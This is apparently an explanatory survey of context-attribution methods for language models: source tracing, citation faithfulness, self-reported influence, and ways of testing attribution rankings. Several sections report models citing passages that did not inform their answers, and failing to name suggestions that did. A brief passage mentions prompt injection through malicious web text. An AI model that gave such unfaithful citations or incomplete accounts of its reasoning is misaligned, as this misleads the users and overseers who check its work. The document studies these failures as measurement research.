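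Three other models then answered the same questions. LMLineage identified the labelled source type for 72.5% of their sentences on average, compared with 49.7% for a method that compared each output sentence with every input sentence. LMLineage took 12 to 15 seconds per answer, while the other method took 206 to 355.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence even that the method finds the right text. The labels were made for Qwen's sentences, but the new answers were worded differently and had between 63 and 70 sentences, so some labels may not fit. When Hou and colleagues combined the ten questions into conversations of 3 to 40 turns, accuracy was between 55% and 63%. They acknowledge the need for independent labels and a larger test. They also have an interest in the method's success, because a patent application accompanies the work.

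The labels also can't show influence, because no one removed a source to see whether the answer changed. The program's confidence values didn't match how often it chose the right source type. For two of the models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was about 0.18 for the simpler question of whether a sentence came from the input at all.

### The best of thousands of matches

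The slower method did worse partly because it compared very unequal numbers of sentences. The web page typically had 1,000 to 6,000 sentences, while the user prompt had two or three. With thousands of candidates, at least one web sentence is likely to resemble the output by chance.

Suppose the similarities between an output sentence and unrelated sentences follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of three such similarities averages 0.38, while the highest of 3,000 averages about 0.65. If the output sentence came from the user's prompt and has a similarity of 0.60 with it, at least one of 3,000 unrelated web sentences will have a higher similarity about 98% of the time.

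LMLineage reduces this bias by using only one window from each document in the final comparison. Some bias remains because a longer page still has more places where a good window could occur by chance.

The program also makes the opposite error. An answer often repeats words from the question, which can make the question look like the answer's source. In seven of ten test sessions, the user's question scored higher than the web page throughout the first three turns, although the page was labelled as a source.

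### Similar text without influence, and influence without similar text

Suppose the airline's policy page says refunds may take up to seven working days, and the agent writes exactly the same sentence. The similarity is 1, so LMLineage assigns full confidence to the page and none to the model. But this sentence is common on airline websites, and the model may have learned it in training. If so, deleting the page would barely change the sentence's probability.

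Now suppose the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the agent, includes "Resolve doubtful cases in the customer's favour." Because of this instruction, the agent promises a refund instead of asking for a doctor's note. The instruction shares no words with the promise. Embeddings can recognise a paraphrase, but an instruction about how to act need not resemble the resulting action in meaning either. A similarity comparison would therefore attribute the promise to another document and not to the instruction.

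Text similarity can help a reader find text to check against a statement. It can also help trace an attack if the agent repeated the attacker's words. In one of Hou and colleagues' demonstrations, an operator traces a destructive command to the malicious web text that introduced it. An attack that changed the agent's priorities without supplying words for it to repeat would be much harder to find this way.

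### Citations that follow the wording

A model can also cite a source for each statement as it writes. Wallat and colleagues call a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also influenced the statement.

To look for unfaithful citations, they used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite retrieved documents. They took a few words that the model had supported with a citation, appended them to a different document, and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated those words, the model cited the altered document for them 12% of the time if it was a random document, 57% if it was a relevant document the model had not cited before, and 55% if it was one the model had cited for something else.

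Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control that omitted the planted words. The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. Khan and Bhuyan had selected these documents for having a citation, so when they counted any citation of such a document, the rate was 100% without planting. The rates of 79% to 90% after planting are therefore not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

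Khan and Bhuyan's main test used passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, for which the control rate is 0. After they inserted four words from a statement into one of these passages, the model cited the altered passage for that statement in 9.1% to 14.8% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. In one example, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger when naming the actor who played the Joker. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon summary instead, though the correct article was still in the context.

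This shows that matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. The altered passage contains some of the answer's words, and the prompt told the model to use only the passages, so the model may have cited it in a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explanation applied. They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two had rates similar to the original model's, while the third was somewhat worse on one dataset.

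Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where answers came from by changing a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages. If the model still gave the original value, they concluded that it had answered from knowledge stored in its weights. The share of testable claims for which this happened ranged from 1.2% with Qwen2.5-0.5B to 15.7% with Llama-3.1-8B. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters still gave citations for 89% to 100% of these answers, about as often as for answers taken from the passages.

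An automatic check of whether the passages supported each claim did no better than chance at distinguishing the two groups. One reason is that a citation the model added after the fact can still be correct. But on Qwen2.5-7B, the checker also missed answers that contradicted the cited passage after the edit, so the result is partly due to its failure to judge support.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that input-output behaviour alone can't establish faithfulness, and that researchers have to examine the model's internal computation. That is certainly true if they have only a single answer and its citation. Changing the input can show whether the answer depends on a document, though not how the model processed it.

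### Rewarding a citation by removing the cited text

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use removal effects to improve the citations a model generates. For a statement $r$ in a response to context $C$, let $E$ be the set of cited sentences. The reward has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)}_{\text{necessity}} + \underbrace{\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)}_{\text{sufficiency}}.$$

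The necessity score is high if removing the cited text makes the statement much less likely. The sufficiency score is high if the statement remains likely when the cited text is the only context left. The middle terms cancel, which leaves

$$\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

In the earlier refund example, the promise depended on the booking date and either of two documents that stated the policy. Citing the booking date and one policy document earns a reward of 6, because the promise keeps its full value with only these two sources and loses it without them. Citing the booking date alone earns 0. The reward scores sources as a set, so it gives the policy credit that leave-one-out scores miss. But citing the booking date with the other policy document, or with both, also earns 6, so the reward can't show which document the model used.

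Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to cite individual sentences. For each statement, they generated ten possible lists of citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They then used 2,000 document-question pairs to train the model to prefer the selected citations over its original ones. After this training, the model can write citations without additional runs.

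On LongBench-Cite, a collection of long-document tasks, the F1 score rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection alone, 77.9 with training alone, and 79.1 with both. GPT-4o computed these scores by judging whether the cited sentences supported each statement. The improvement doesn't show that the citations became more faithful, because the test measures support rather than the influence that the reward measures.

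The reward is also uninformative when the model already knows a fact. The statement then stays likely whichever sentences are present, so every possible citation gets a reward close to 0, but the selection step still picks the one with the highest reward. Abbas and colleagues tested on their own examples whether the two parts of the reward, necessity and sufficiency, could separate answers based on the passages from answers based on knowledge stored in the model's weights. Averaged over six models, the chance of ranking a pair of such answers correctly was 0.59 for necessity and 0.67 for sufficiency, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

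### Asking the model what it relied on

*Did the Model Use That?* tests a simpler kind of self-report, in which the model is prompted to end its response with a line naming any supplied information its answer depends on, or "none". The supplied information points to a known answer. For example, a user may suggest an answer but say they are unsure.

The experimenters record the model's answer, remove the information, and ask the question four more times. They count the information as *influential* if the model gave the suggested answer with it present but at most once without it. They count it as *non-influential* if the model gave a different answer with it present, or gave the suggested answer at least three times without it. They exclude the remaining cases, where the model gave the suggested answer with the information present and exactly twice without it.

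An *omission* is a failure to name influential information. A *false attribution* names information that was not influential. *Balanced accuracy* is 1 minus the average of the two error rates. A model that always writes "none" has an omission rate of 100% and a false attribution rate of 0%, so it scores 0.50, the same as random guessing.

Eleven leading commercial models answered 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. Their balanced accuracy at reporting whether a suggestion had influenced them ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. Nine of the models each failed to name at least 69% of the suggestions that influenced them. Claude Opus 5.5 omitted 90% and GPT-6.1-sol 83%, though both wrongly named fewer than 5% of the suggestions that had not influenced them. GPT-5 mini omitted only 29% of the influential suggestions but wrongly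 named 65% of the non-influential ones. GPT-5.5 had the highest balanced accuracy, omitting 45% and wrongly naming 23%.

How often a model reports one type of influential information doesn't predict how often it reports another. Gemini 3.1 Pro named only 8% of influential user suggestions, but it named 92% of influential answer keys in the system prompt, based on 40 cases.

### Training the report against measured influence

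The same researchers developed CREDIT, a training method that uses these removal tests to correct a model's reports. They take the model's own responses and rewrite only the final line, naming the information if removing it changed the answer and writing "none" otherwise. They then train the model on the corrected responses, with examples that include user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI.

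The table gives the error rates for user suggestions on 105 trivia questions that were not in the training data.

| Model | Omissions before and after | False attributions before and after | Balanced accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100%, 14% | 1%, 14% | 0.49, 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19%, 6% | 21%, 14% | 0.80, 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66%, 7% | 14%, 20% | 0.60, 0.87 |
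| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56%, 19% | 19%, 12% | 0.62, 0.85 |

False attributions increased in two of the four models, but by much less than omissions fell. For Qwen3-8B, training on the same final lines in shuffled order left balanced accuracy at 0.50, so learning the format was not enough. Telling the untrained model to name information only if its answer would change without it gave 0.51. Another version learned to acknowledge influential suggestions in its written reasoning and scored 0.74 there, but still only 0.50 on its final line.

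Part of the improvement requires no self-knowledge. A rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer on their own. A better test uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, and this rule scores 0.50 on it. On this test, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77 and Qwen3-14B's from 0.68 to 0.82, so the trained models had learned something beyond checking for agreement. They may still have learned to predict which questions they could answer without the suggestion, instead of detecting what happened inside them as they answered.

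The gains carried over only partly to other settings. Two kinds of hint were absent from the training data: answers embedded in the question's metadata and users who claimed expertise. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 on the first and from 0.68 to 0.79 on the second, but with different wording these gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08. Accuracy barely improved for notes in the system prompt, from 0.62 to 0.63. For longer passages that argued for a wrong answer, it rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84, depending on the training run.

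The variety of training examples also mattered. When Qwen3-8B trained only on user suggestions, its balanced accuracy for tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it usually wrote "none" when a tool result had influenced it. Even the model trained on all four types had trouble when two pieces of information supported different answers. Its score on this test rose from 0.64 to 0.75, but both Qwen models named another AI's answer in only 8% to 9% of the cases where it influenced them.

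These tests use questions with one short answer and information that states or argues for a particular answer. But a long agent reply may combine ten tool results, none of which contains the conclusion. The removal test also misses the influence of duplicated information, as leave-one-out scores do. If two documents stated the refund policy and a report named both, the test would count two false attributions, although the agent couldn't have promised the refund without at least one of them.

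## Comparing the rankings and testing them

Two attribution methods can rank the same context items differently. If they disagree about the airline transcript, for example, one may be wrong, or both may be correctly measuring different quantities. Separately, two tests can disagree about which method is better, and the choice of method then depends on how someone plans to use the scores.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

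Suppose a removal method and an attention method rank five items from the airline conversation.

| Rank | Removal method | Attention method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insurance field | Cancellation notice |
| 2 | Customer's illness | Insurance field |
| 3 | Policy page | Policy page |
| 4 | Cancellation notice | Customer's illness |
| 5 | Greeting | Greeting |

*Top-k overlap* is the number of items that both methods place in their top $k$, divided by $k$. Here the top threes share the insurance field and the policy page, so the overlap is 2/3, or 0.67. This is only slightly above 0.60, the average overlap at $k = 3$ for two random rankings of five items.

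Kendall's τ is 0.2, because the two methods put six of the ten pairs of items in the same order and four in the opposite order. Random rankings have an average τ of 0, which makes the value easier to interpret. But τ gives a swap at the bottom of the list as much weight as a swap at the top.

*Rank-biased overlap* (RBO) gives the top of the list more weight. It averages the top-$d$ overlap $A_d$ over every depth $d$:

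$$\text{RBO} = (1-\rho)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}\rho^{\,d-1}A_d,$$

where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weight falls. With $\rho = 0.5$, the top item alone carries half the weight. The example then scores 0.33, if we count the overlap beyond the fifth place as 1. With $\rho = 0.8$, it scores 0.68. An RBO value therefore means little without its $\rho$.

### How much methods disagree

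Jain and Wallace had treated attention's weak correlation with other measures of importance as evidence against attention. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) asked whether the other measures agree with one another. They trained DistilBERT, a small transformer, on five text-classification datasets. For 500 texts from each dataset, they ranked all the tokens with attention and five other methods. Four of these use gradients, and the fifth, LIME, randomly removes words and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in output. The table gives the average τ as a range across the datasets.

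| Methods compared | Average Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Attention and each of the other five | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| LIME and each of the four gradient methods | 0.00 to 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 to 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39 to 0.55 |

The last pair agreed best, but Grad-SHAP is built on integrated gradients, so the two methods aren't independent. Some of the remaining disagreement may be harmless, because most words in a film review hardly affect its classification. Their order is close to random, which pulls τ towards 0 even when two methods agree on the few words that matter.

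Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by its correlation with other methods, because none of those methods is an established standard. They suggested asking people whether the explanations match their intuition for a particular use. That would measure plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg had argued should play no part in a test of faithfulness.

Disagreement also causes trouble in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one said that score sizes from different methods were not comparable. They instead compared the top-ranked features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Krishna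 and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Attribution methods disagree partly because they mark different words in the same phrase, as Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) found in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*. They applied six methods to a DistilBERT model that judged whether one sentence followed from another. In 1,951 phrases consisting of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", the plain gradient marked the noun. In 899 of these, gradient times input marked only the determiner, so the two methods had no marked word in common within the phrase.

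When Kamp and colleagues counted phrases instead of words, average agreement between pairs of methods rose from 0.61 to 0.69. On their scale, 0.5 means that two methods chose nothing in common and 1 means that they made identical choices. But chance agreement also rises, because a sentence has fewer phrases than words. When they shuffled each method's scores and compared them with the originals, agreement averaged about 0.58 for words and 0.66 for phrases. Agreement between methods therefore exceeded chance by only about 0.03 in both cases. For context attribution, whether a method picks "the" or "ships" makes little difference if the scored items are whole sentences or documents.

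All these figures come from classifiers. No published study seems to report how well removal, attention and gradient methods agree on the ranking of context items for a current generative model. The closest studies compare an approximation with the quantity it approximates, such as leave-one-out scores from a small model with those from a large one. It is therefore unknown how much disagreement a developer would see in an agent today.

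### Why agreement doesn't prove faithfulness

Two methods can agree because they miss the same influence. In the earlier refund example, the promise requires the booking date C and either of two policy documents, A and B, while the baggage notice D is irrelevant. Leave-one-out and gradient times input both give C a score of 6 and the rest 0, so someone who relied on these scores might delete both policy documents and lose the basis for the promise.

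Kamp and colleagues cautiously defend agreement between methods as evidence of faithfulness. They argue that a scientific result confirmed by different means is more likely to be right, so a method that disagrees with most others is more likely to be unfaithful. This argument holds only if the methods make independent errors. If most of the methods compared are gradient methods that share an error, a correct removal method can look unfaithful because it disagrees with them.

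Disagreement between rankings is just as hard to interpret, since leave-one-out scores and Shapley values differ even when computed exactly. Finding out which ranking suits a purpose requires testing each ranking's predictions about the model.

### Tests based on removal

Let $T_k$ be the $k$ items that a method scores highest. For a response $R$, a query $Q$ and a context $C$, *Drop@k* is the fall in log-probability when those items disappear:

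$$\text{Drop@}k = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus T_k, Q).$$

*Comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency* usually work with plain probabilities. In the notation above, the definitions that Zaman and Belinkov (2022) use in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(R \mid C, Q) - p(R \mid C \setminus T_k, Q),$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(R \mid C, Q) - p(R \mid T_k, Q).$$

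A good ranking has a high comprehensiveness score, because removing its top $k$ items degrades the response, and a low sufficiency score, because keeping only those items preserves it. Since the outcome can depend on $k$, Zaman and Belinkov average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) uses the scores themselves instead of only the top items. One draws random subsets $S_1, \ldots, S_m$ of the context and measures the output $f(S_j)$ for each, such as the log-probability of the response. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores $\tau_i$ of its items. LDS is the rank correlation between the measured and predicted values:

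$$\text{LDS} = \text{rank correlation}\Big(f(S_j),\ \sum_{i \in S_j}\tau_i\Big)\ \text{over } j = 1, \ldots, m.$$

In the refund example, removing C is enough to destroy the promise, so any ranking with C first has a Drop@k of 6 for every $k$. Drop@k therefore can't show whether the other items are ranked correctly, but keeping only the top two items can. The promise loses nothing if those items are C and A, but it loses the full 6 if they are C and D. Leave-one-out scores don't distinguish the two pairs, because A and D both score 0.

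Over all 16 subsets, LDS is 0.77 for the leave-one-out scores and 0.86 for both the Shapley values and the surrogate weights. Because LDS compares only the order of the predictions, it doesn't reveal the surrogate's error of 3 when both policy documents are missing.

### A comparison of four methods

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley using Drop@k and LDS. The table shows the four methods' results on HotpotQA's 7,410 validation questions. Each cell lists Drop@1 first, then LDS.

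| Method | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 41.7, 0.87 | 45.2, 0.87 | 26.5, 0.77 |
| AttriBoT | 23.3, 0.76 | 92.2, 0.85 | 27.0, 0.75 |
| TracLLM | 22.3, 0.71 | 88.7, 0.81 | 25.8, 0.73 |
| TokenShapley | 0.9, 0.12 | 3.5, 0.12 | 1.2, 0.11 |

With Qwen3-8B, ContextCite has the highest LDS but less than half of AttriBoT's Drop@1, so the two tests rank these methods in opposite order. This can happen because ContextCite fits its weights to the effects of removing about half the context, while AttriBoT estimates the effect of removing one item.

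With LLaMA-3-8B, ContextCite scores highest on both measures, but its lead on Drop@1 is puzzling. The Drop@1 of any ranking is the leave-one-out score of its top item, so no ranking of the same items can beat an exact leave-one-out ranking. If removing ContextCite's top item lowered the log-probability by an average of 41.7, exact leave-one-out scoring would have lowered it by at least as much. AttriBoT's Drop@1 was 23.3, at most 56% of the attainable value.

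Approximation error is one possible explanation, because AttriBoT's shortcuts can discard an influential item before scoring it exactly. This would have to happen often, or to items with very large effects, to lose 44% of the attainable fall. AttriBoT's developers found that shortcut scores generally stayed close to exact ones on the same dataset, although they tested other models.

The other explanation is that the two methods were set up differently. If ContextCite scored larger units than AttriBoT, removing its top item would delete more text. The two methods may also have received different responses or prompts. Trinh and colleagues give the exact leave-one-out formula for AttriBoT's score but don't say which shortcuts they applied or how they divided the contexts. The reported result would be impossible if they had used the exact formula and given both methods the same items and responses.

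Their other figures suggest that the set-up is responsible. Replacing LLaMA-3-8B with Qwen3-8B raised the Drop@1 of AttriBoT and TracLLM on HotpotQA about fourfold, but raised ContextCite's by only 8%. The pattern was similar on TyDiQA, another question-answering dataset, and on news summaries, where AttriBoT's Drop@1 roughly doubled or more while ContextCite's changed by 4% or less. It is hard to see why a change of model would affect every method except ContextCite.

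The results on two further datasets, MS MARCO and Natural Questions, look as theory predicts. AttriBoT was slightly ahead of ContextCite on Drop@1 for all three models, with the two within 5% of each other. ContextCite led on Drop@3 and Drop@5, where the effect of removing items together matters. The large gaps on HotpotQA, some favoring AttriBoT and others ContextCite, are therefore weak evidence that either method is better. Trinh and colleagues give no error bars, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a difference between 23 and 42 on thousands of questions.

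ContextCite had the highest LDS in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, but its lead over AttriBoT ranged from 0.01 to 0.11. TokenShapley's LDS was between 0.11 and 0.58. It attributes the response to context tokens that match it, so there is little reason to expect its scores to predict the effect of removing other text.

### Judging removal methods by removal

Trinh and colleagues argue that these tests favour methods that use the same operation as the test. A method scores well on Drop@1 if it finds the largest leave-one-out effect, and AttriBoT is designed to estimate those effects. LDS measures how well a method predicts the effects of random removals, which ContextCite is directly fitted to do. Trinh and colleagues' own test, based on whether the model still answers correctly, ranked the methods differently.

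Many users want to know how removing context items would change the output. Someone who plans to delete half of a long conversation should prefer the method that best predicts the effect of that deletion. A removal test is fair for this purpose, even if it favors methods designed to predict the effects of removal.

This reply works only if the test uses removals that weren't used to fit the scores, as the ContextCite paper suggests. The result also applies only to the amount of context removed in the test. LDS measured with half the context missing doesn't show how well scores predict the effect of removing one document, and Drop@1 doesn't show how well they predict the effect of removing five.

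A test on new removals misses errors that affect both the scores and the test. For example, if deleting an item makes the transcript incoherent, both will overstate that item's influence. To find such errors, researchers need a test that changes the input in another way.

### Controlling how much text remains

A test can also favour a method because of how much text the test leaves in place. Huang and Chan found this problem in a test that sets token embeddings to zero at random instead of deleting tokens. In the sufficiency version, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying. The test therefore keeps more of the text when a method's scores are generally high, which helps preserve the model's output whether or not the scores are right.

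On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the plain gradient kept 18 to 21. Random scores did better on this test, getting 0.132 compared with 0.089 for the best of those three methods (higher is better).

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power $\alpha$, chosen so that the new scores average a target $\pi$. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 average 0.45. With a target of 0.25, $\alpha$ is 2, and the scores become 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the tokens.

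They measure the change in the model's next-token probabilities by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ be the change when high-scored tokens tend to stay, $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ the change when they tend to disappear, and $\Delta_0$ the change when all embeddings are zero. The two measures are

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}.$$

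Higher scores are better for both measures, unlike in the earlier definition of sufficiency. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

The Grad-ELLM paper tested nine sets of scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, including random scores and those from Grad-ELLM, its own hybrid of attention and gradients. Averaged over five datasets, Grad-ELLM had the highest comprehensiveness on both models. It scored 0.919 on one and 0.520 on the other, compared with 0.887 and 0.517 for DeepLIFT. No method clearly led on sufficiency.

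Grad-ELLM's lead in these averages depends heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which it scored 2.398. Its other four results were all below 0.8, and without BoolQ its average would be 0.55, slightly below plain attention's 0.57. Huang and Chan also tried several settings for the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines on each dataset and model, and kept the one that did best on these same measures. That gives Grad-ELLM an advantage over methods run with fixed settings.

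Every method beat random scores on average sufficiency, but some did worse than random on comprehensiveness. These were attention and two other methods on one model, and the plain gradient and gradient times input on the other. With Llama-3.1-70B, gradient times input also scored below random, at 0.372 compared with 0.377. Huang and Chan report that the methods' advantage over random scores appeared only at targets above about 0.5. They could not tell whether this was because the model needs a lot of surrounding text to do the task or because the methods put their top tokens in the wrong order.

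Ordinary deletion and insertion tests ranked the methods in yet another order. These tests remove or add tokens from the top of each ranking and record how often the chosen class changes. Methods that measure or follow how information moves between tokens did best at deletion, with Value Zeroing first on Llama-3.1-8B and attention first on Mistral. At insertion, DeepLIFT came first on Llama-3.1-8B and the plain gradient came first on Mistral. Grad-ELLM did worse at insertion than every method except ReAGent and random scores. Huang and Chan attribute this to Grad-ELLM giving many tokens similar scores, so that a little noise can change their order.

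### Replacing words with natural text

Setting embeddings to zero still produces an input unlike ordinary text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used a second language model to rewrite the words that an attribution method ranks highest. Their test works as follows:

1. The model under study assigns a label to a text, such as "positive" for a film review.
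2. An attribution method ranks the tokens, and the experimenters mask the top 10%.
3. An editor model fills the gaps with words meant to produce a different label.
4. If the label doesn't change, the experimenters mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

A method does well if the editor can change the label by rewriting only a small part of the text. The study tested two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned on each task and one trained only to follow instructions. The editors were two Pythia models and GPT-J.

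To check how natural the altered texts were, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured the share to which Gemma assigned a lower probability than it did to 99% of the original sentences. For the instruction-following version of Gemma, with three of the attribution methods on film reviews, this share was 20% to 81% after erasing tokens, 93% to 100% after replacing them with placeholders, and 1% to 11% after rewriting. For the version trained on the task, the share was at most 3% for every type of alteration.

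The choice of replacement also affected how the methods ranked. On the instruction-following version, the three editors produced similar rankings, while erasing, placeholders and masked attention produced different ones. All the replacements gave similar rankings on the version trained on the task. A test that works on a specialised classifier may therefore be unreliable for a general assistant.

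The attribution methods had modest results. On film reviews, using the version of Gemma trained on the task, the smallest editor had to rewrite an average of 33.5% of the text when it followed the size of the gradient, 44.6% when it followed a random ranking, and 45.7% when it followed integrated gradients. With the instruction-following version, it had to rewrite 40.8% using the best method and 44.8% using a random ranking. When that version sorted news by topic, no method consistently beat a random ranking. The 50% limit compresses these differences, because a text whose label never changes counts as 50%.

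Unlike removal, this test can create influence that the original words lacked, because the editor's new words are meant to produce the other label. If it changes "a long film" to "an awful film", the ranking scores well for marking "long", which may have had no effect on the label. The test is therefore better suited to finding where tampering with a document could alter the output than to finding which words produced the original answer. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also tested only classification, where the editor has a clear target, whereas a long reply has no single opposite.

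### Tests that leave the text intact

Zaman and Belinkov used translations instead of altered text. They reasoned that a faithful method should mark corresponding words in both languages. They gave a multilingual model the same pair of sentences in English and in another language, matched the words across the two versions, and correlated their scores.

Gradient times input reached a correlation of 0.72 when the numbers for each word were combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. It reached only 0.06 when the numbers were averaged, because positive and negative values then cancel out. How the numbers were combined made more difference than the choice between most methods.

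The second-ranked method, at 0.70, scores a word by the size of the model's internal activations. Its scores are consistent across languages, but they would be the same whichever output someone asked about. Consistency is therefore not enough to show that a method is faithful, even if a faithful method should be consistent.

A more direct test uses answers that can be traced to their source. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes giving a model two documents, one of which it uses for its answer. A good method should rank words from that document above words from the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports such a test, in which ablation and a method based on selected attention heads did better than integrated gradients and attention weights. In long contexts, the results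 also depended on whether the document the model used came first or second. This test doesn't require removing any context, but it works only when the answer makes clear which document the model used, and it can't test a conclusion that combines both.

### Running a comparison

A developer who wants to choose a method for a particular system can adapt these tests as follows:

1. **Choose the intervention that matches the use.** To decide whether to delete one document, remove one document. To shorten conversations by half, remove random halves. To find planted instructions, remove the top five passages together and check whether the attack still works. To learn how a false record would spread, change the record's content.
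2. **Fix the items, responses and target spans for all methods.** The target span can matter more than the method. Abbas and colleagues tried to separate answers based on retrieved passages from answers based on the model's own knowledge. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the context gave an average success rate of 0.79 at the disputed word and about 0.70 or less over the whole sentence, where 0.50 is guessing.
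3. **Hold out removals and examples.** Use some to fit surrogates and choose settings such as the number of layers. Use others, which no method has seen, for the final comparison.
4. **Include a random ranking and a recency ranking.** A recency ranking simply puts the latest item first. In conversations, the latest turn is often relevant, so a method can look good merely by favouring it. In the airline example, the single-pass scores put turn 27 first, exactly as a recency ranking would. Trinh and colleagues' comparison includes neither baseline.
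5. **Compute exact leave-one-out scores on a sample.** Their Drop@1 is the highest possible for single items. A method that reaches 90% of it has little left to gain, and one that exceeds it reveals an error in the set-up.
6. **Report uncertainty for the difference between methods.** Compare the methods on the same responses, because some responses depend on the context much more than others. If several responses come from one conversation, treat the conversation as the unit when estimating the error.

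Suppose two methods differ by an average of 0.4 in Drop@3 over 200 independent responses, and the differences have a standard deviation of 3. The standard error is $3/\sqrt{200} = 0.21$, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.82. One method did better on average, but the interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference. Results can also vary between models. When Abbas and colleagues made this kind of paired comparison between their word-level measure and leave-one-out scores, the difference was statistically significant on four of six models.

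## When the model already knows what the context says

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant how to add a row to a table in version 1 of pandas, a Python library. The context includes a documentation page that names the function `df.append()`, and the assistant recommends it. The model already learned the function in training, so the answer has a log-probability of −0.02 with the page and −0.03 without it. The page's leave-one-out score is the difference, 0.01, which is about what an irrelevant page would get.

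Trinh and colleagues give a similar example and consider such a score misleading. The page supports the answer, so a system that discards low-scoring items could throw away the evidence a reader needs to check it. They want scores to reflect the role of the knowledge a passage carries rather than the effect of its text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept near-zero scores in such cases because their method measures what caused the output, though they grant that users may find this unintuitive.

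### The WMDP-Cyber++ experiment

In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues tested how in-weight knowledge affects attribution scores by teaching models new material and scoring the same passages before and after. Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about computer security. The questions come from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could be misused, which also supplies two collections of text for research on making models forget. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned the models on one collection and held out the other. They built the context for each question as follows:

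1. Split both collections into passages of 500 tokens, and retrieve the ten from each that best match the question and its correct answer.
2. Have GPT-4o rate each passage's relevance from 0 to 10, and keep the top three from each collection.
3. Shuffle the six passages and have GPT-4o rewrite them as one coherent document, with a marker to show where each passage begins.

Researchers applied ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley to LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on questions asked without context from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

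### Measuring the scores by correct answers

Two of the measures use the accuracy of the base model, before fine-tuning. Let $a_{\text{none}}$ be its accuracy with no context, $a_{\text{full}}$ with all six passages, $a_{\text{top}}$ with only the $k$ highest-scored passages, and $a_{\text{rest}}$ with those $k$ removed. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{a_{\text{top}} - a_{\text{none}}}{a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{rest}}}{a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{none}}}.$$

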